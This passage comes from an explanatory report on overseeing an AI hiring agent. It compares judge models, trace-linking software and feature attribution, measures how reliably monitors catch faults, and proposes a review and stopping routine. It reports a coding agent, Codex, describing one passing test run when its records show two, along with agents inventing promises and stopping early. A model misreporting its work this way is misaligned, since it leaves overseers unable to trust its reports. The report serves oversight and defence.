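paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged.

The result was zero for all four types. The judge was flagging certain kinds of request and had no information about the faults.

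The same model did far better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 correct runs. But it caught only 9 of 50 replies that contained an invented promise, and 8 of those 9 used the same sentence. A smaller model caught 99% of the faults, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its flags were useless for telling faulty runs from correct ones. Taking a majority vote of three verdicts tripled the cost without a measurable gain.

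Suppose 5% of 10,000 screening runs are faulty. At Mohammadi's rates, the judge that saw only outcomes would flag about 310 of the 500 faulty runs and 3,100 of the 9,500 correct ones. The step-by-step judge would flag about 430 of the faulty runs. It raised no false alarms on the 100 correct runs in the test, but with so few runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, which would mean about 340 false alarms. An employer should therefore test a judge on many more than 100 correct records.

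Planted faults may also be easier to catch than real ones. When a language model ran the support desk itself, a program found faults in 13 of 60 runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-by-step judge flagged 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops.

An employer could validate a judge by taking correct hiring records, changing one thing in each, such as the version of the job description the agent read, and comparing how often the judge flags the original and altered records. The employer should add real failures to this test set as it finds them. A judge's accuracy also depends on its instructions. Park and colleagues raised a judge's detection of missing steps from 31% to 79% by describing the types of error, without increasing false alarms. Asking specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90%, but the judge then flagged half of the sound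 explanations.

A judge that reads only the CV and the trace can't tell whether an unmentioned career break decided the outcome, and no instruction can supply the missing information.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

Even a true statement takes time to verify when the evidence is among hundreds of log entries. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that helps a reviewer find that evidence. The software keeps an unchanged copy of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. A language model then groups these records into units of work, such as a command and its output, and groups the units into phases, such as inspection or validation.

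The model also adds labelled links, so an action can "use" or "produce" a file and a finding can "support" a claim. A reviewer starts from a claim and follows the links back to the original records. For the importer's claim that only rail would deliver by 17 March, the links should lead to the road and rail quotes and the port's queue.

Kim and colleagues give two examples of OpenAI's coding agent Codex at work. In the first, Codex analysed air-quality data, and the links connected the daily pattern it reported to a plot, the tables behind it and the script that produced them, including a failed first attempt. In the second, Codex added a function to a software library and reported one passing test run, but the records showed two test runs. The second run covered a special case that Codex had handled only after the first.

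The examples show that the software can make a long session easier to navigate. But Kim and colleagues didn't test it on reviewers or compare it with an ordinary log, so it's unclear whether reviewers catch more errors or work faster with it. A model infers the links and can get them wrong, so reviewers still have to open the records. And because reviewers start from the agent's claims, they could easily miss a career break that no claim mentions.

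### Scoring features or diagnosing the run

Feature attribution, another way to explain failures, scores each feature of an input by its influence on a prediction. Chaduvula and colleagues compared it with trace-based diagnosis, in which a judge model reads the whole run and marks which of six kinds of problem occurred.

On 50 simulated airline-service tasks, the clearest warning sign was an agent losing track of the current state, for instance by relying on outdated information. The judge found this in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. These percentages imply 19 failures, although the paper reports 22 elsewhere. With so few runs, the difference would not be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for six categories. Incorrect tool use, another supposed problem, was more common in successful runs.

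The researchers then trained a simple model to predict success from the judge's six yes-or-no marks and applied SHAP, a widely used attribution method, to that model. SHAP ranked failure to follow the customer's intent first and losing track of the state second. It couldn't show where a particular run went wrong, which was almost inevitable with only those marks as input. The comparison doesn't test attribution on the agent itself.

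An employer could use attribution scores to summarise which problems tend to accompany overturned decisions across thousands of cases. A reviewer still needs to read the trace of an individual run to find out what happened to one applicant.

### A proposed review routine for 10,000 applicants a month

The following routine is a proposal based on this evidence. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and its quantities are starting points. Suppose the agent rejects 7,500 of the 10,000 applicants and a reviewer needs ten minutes per case.

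| Cases | Number a month | How to choose them |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections | 300 | At random |
| Invitations | 100 | At random |
| Second reviews by another person | 50 | At random from the 400 above |
| Planted faults and their clean originals | 20 | Ten pairs |
| Rejections that became invitations on a rerun | 100 | At random from those found |
| Failed record checks, mentions of protected characteristics, complaints | About 150 | All |

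This comes to 720 reviews, or 120 hours, a month. The employer can use only the random samples to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes, because the rules select suspicious cases. If 1% of rejections are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong rejection. The second reviews show how often people disagree with each other, which the employer needs to know to interpret their disagreements with the agent.

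The rejections that change on a rerun are likely to be close calls, where a small hidden penalty can decide the outcome. The planted pairs test whether reviewers can tell faulty records from clean ones. If reviewers flag both equally often over several months, or flag the faulty ones less, their failure to find faults in other records is very weak evidence that those records are sound.

The reviewer should see the CV and the job description, then record a decision and a reason before the screen shows the agent's decision. The screen should next show the agent's actions and the results of any automatic checks, and then the trace, with each factual claim linked to the relevant line of the CV. Because people are bad at noticing omissions unaided, the screen should also list beside the trace any factor on this CV that shifted decisions in earlier tests but doesn't appear in the trace, such as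 "two-year career break".

Some findings should stop the agent after one confirmed case, because the same fault could affect many other applicants. These include a decision with no record, a decision based on another applicant's CV, and a trace that gives a protected characteristic as a reason for rejection.

For ordinary mistakes, the employer needs to set a limit in advance. If it tolerates an error rate of 2%, it should expect about six wrong rejections in the sample of 300. It could stop the agent if it finds 12 or more, which would happen by chance in about 2% of months at a 2% error rate. If the true rate were 5%, the employer would stop the agent in roughly four months out of five.

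Reading cases won't reveal most hidden factors, so the employer also has to run paired tests and compare invitation rates. It should stop the agent if a paired test finds a significant effect of a protected characteristic, or if one group's invitation rate falls below four-fifths of another's. Kitahara and Yamaguchi recommend checking against the same four-fifths ratio before deployment.

At this volume, a gap can pass the four-fifths check and still need attention. If the agent invites 26.5% of 5,000 men and 23.5% of 5,000 women in a month, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand months. The employer should investigate, starting with whether the men and women applied for different jobs.

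Stopping the agent means no rejection goes out until a person has decided the case without seeing the agent's recommendation. If the fault concerns one job description, the employer can stop the agent for that job only. Before restarting the agent, the employer should fix the fault, repeat the test that found it, and reconsider the rejections made since the agent last passed that test. Reviewers need the authority to stop the agent themselves, because a manager with an urgent vacancy has a reason to keep it running.
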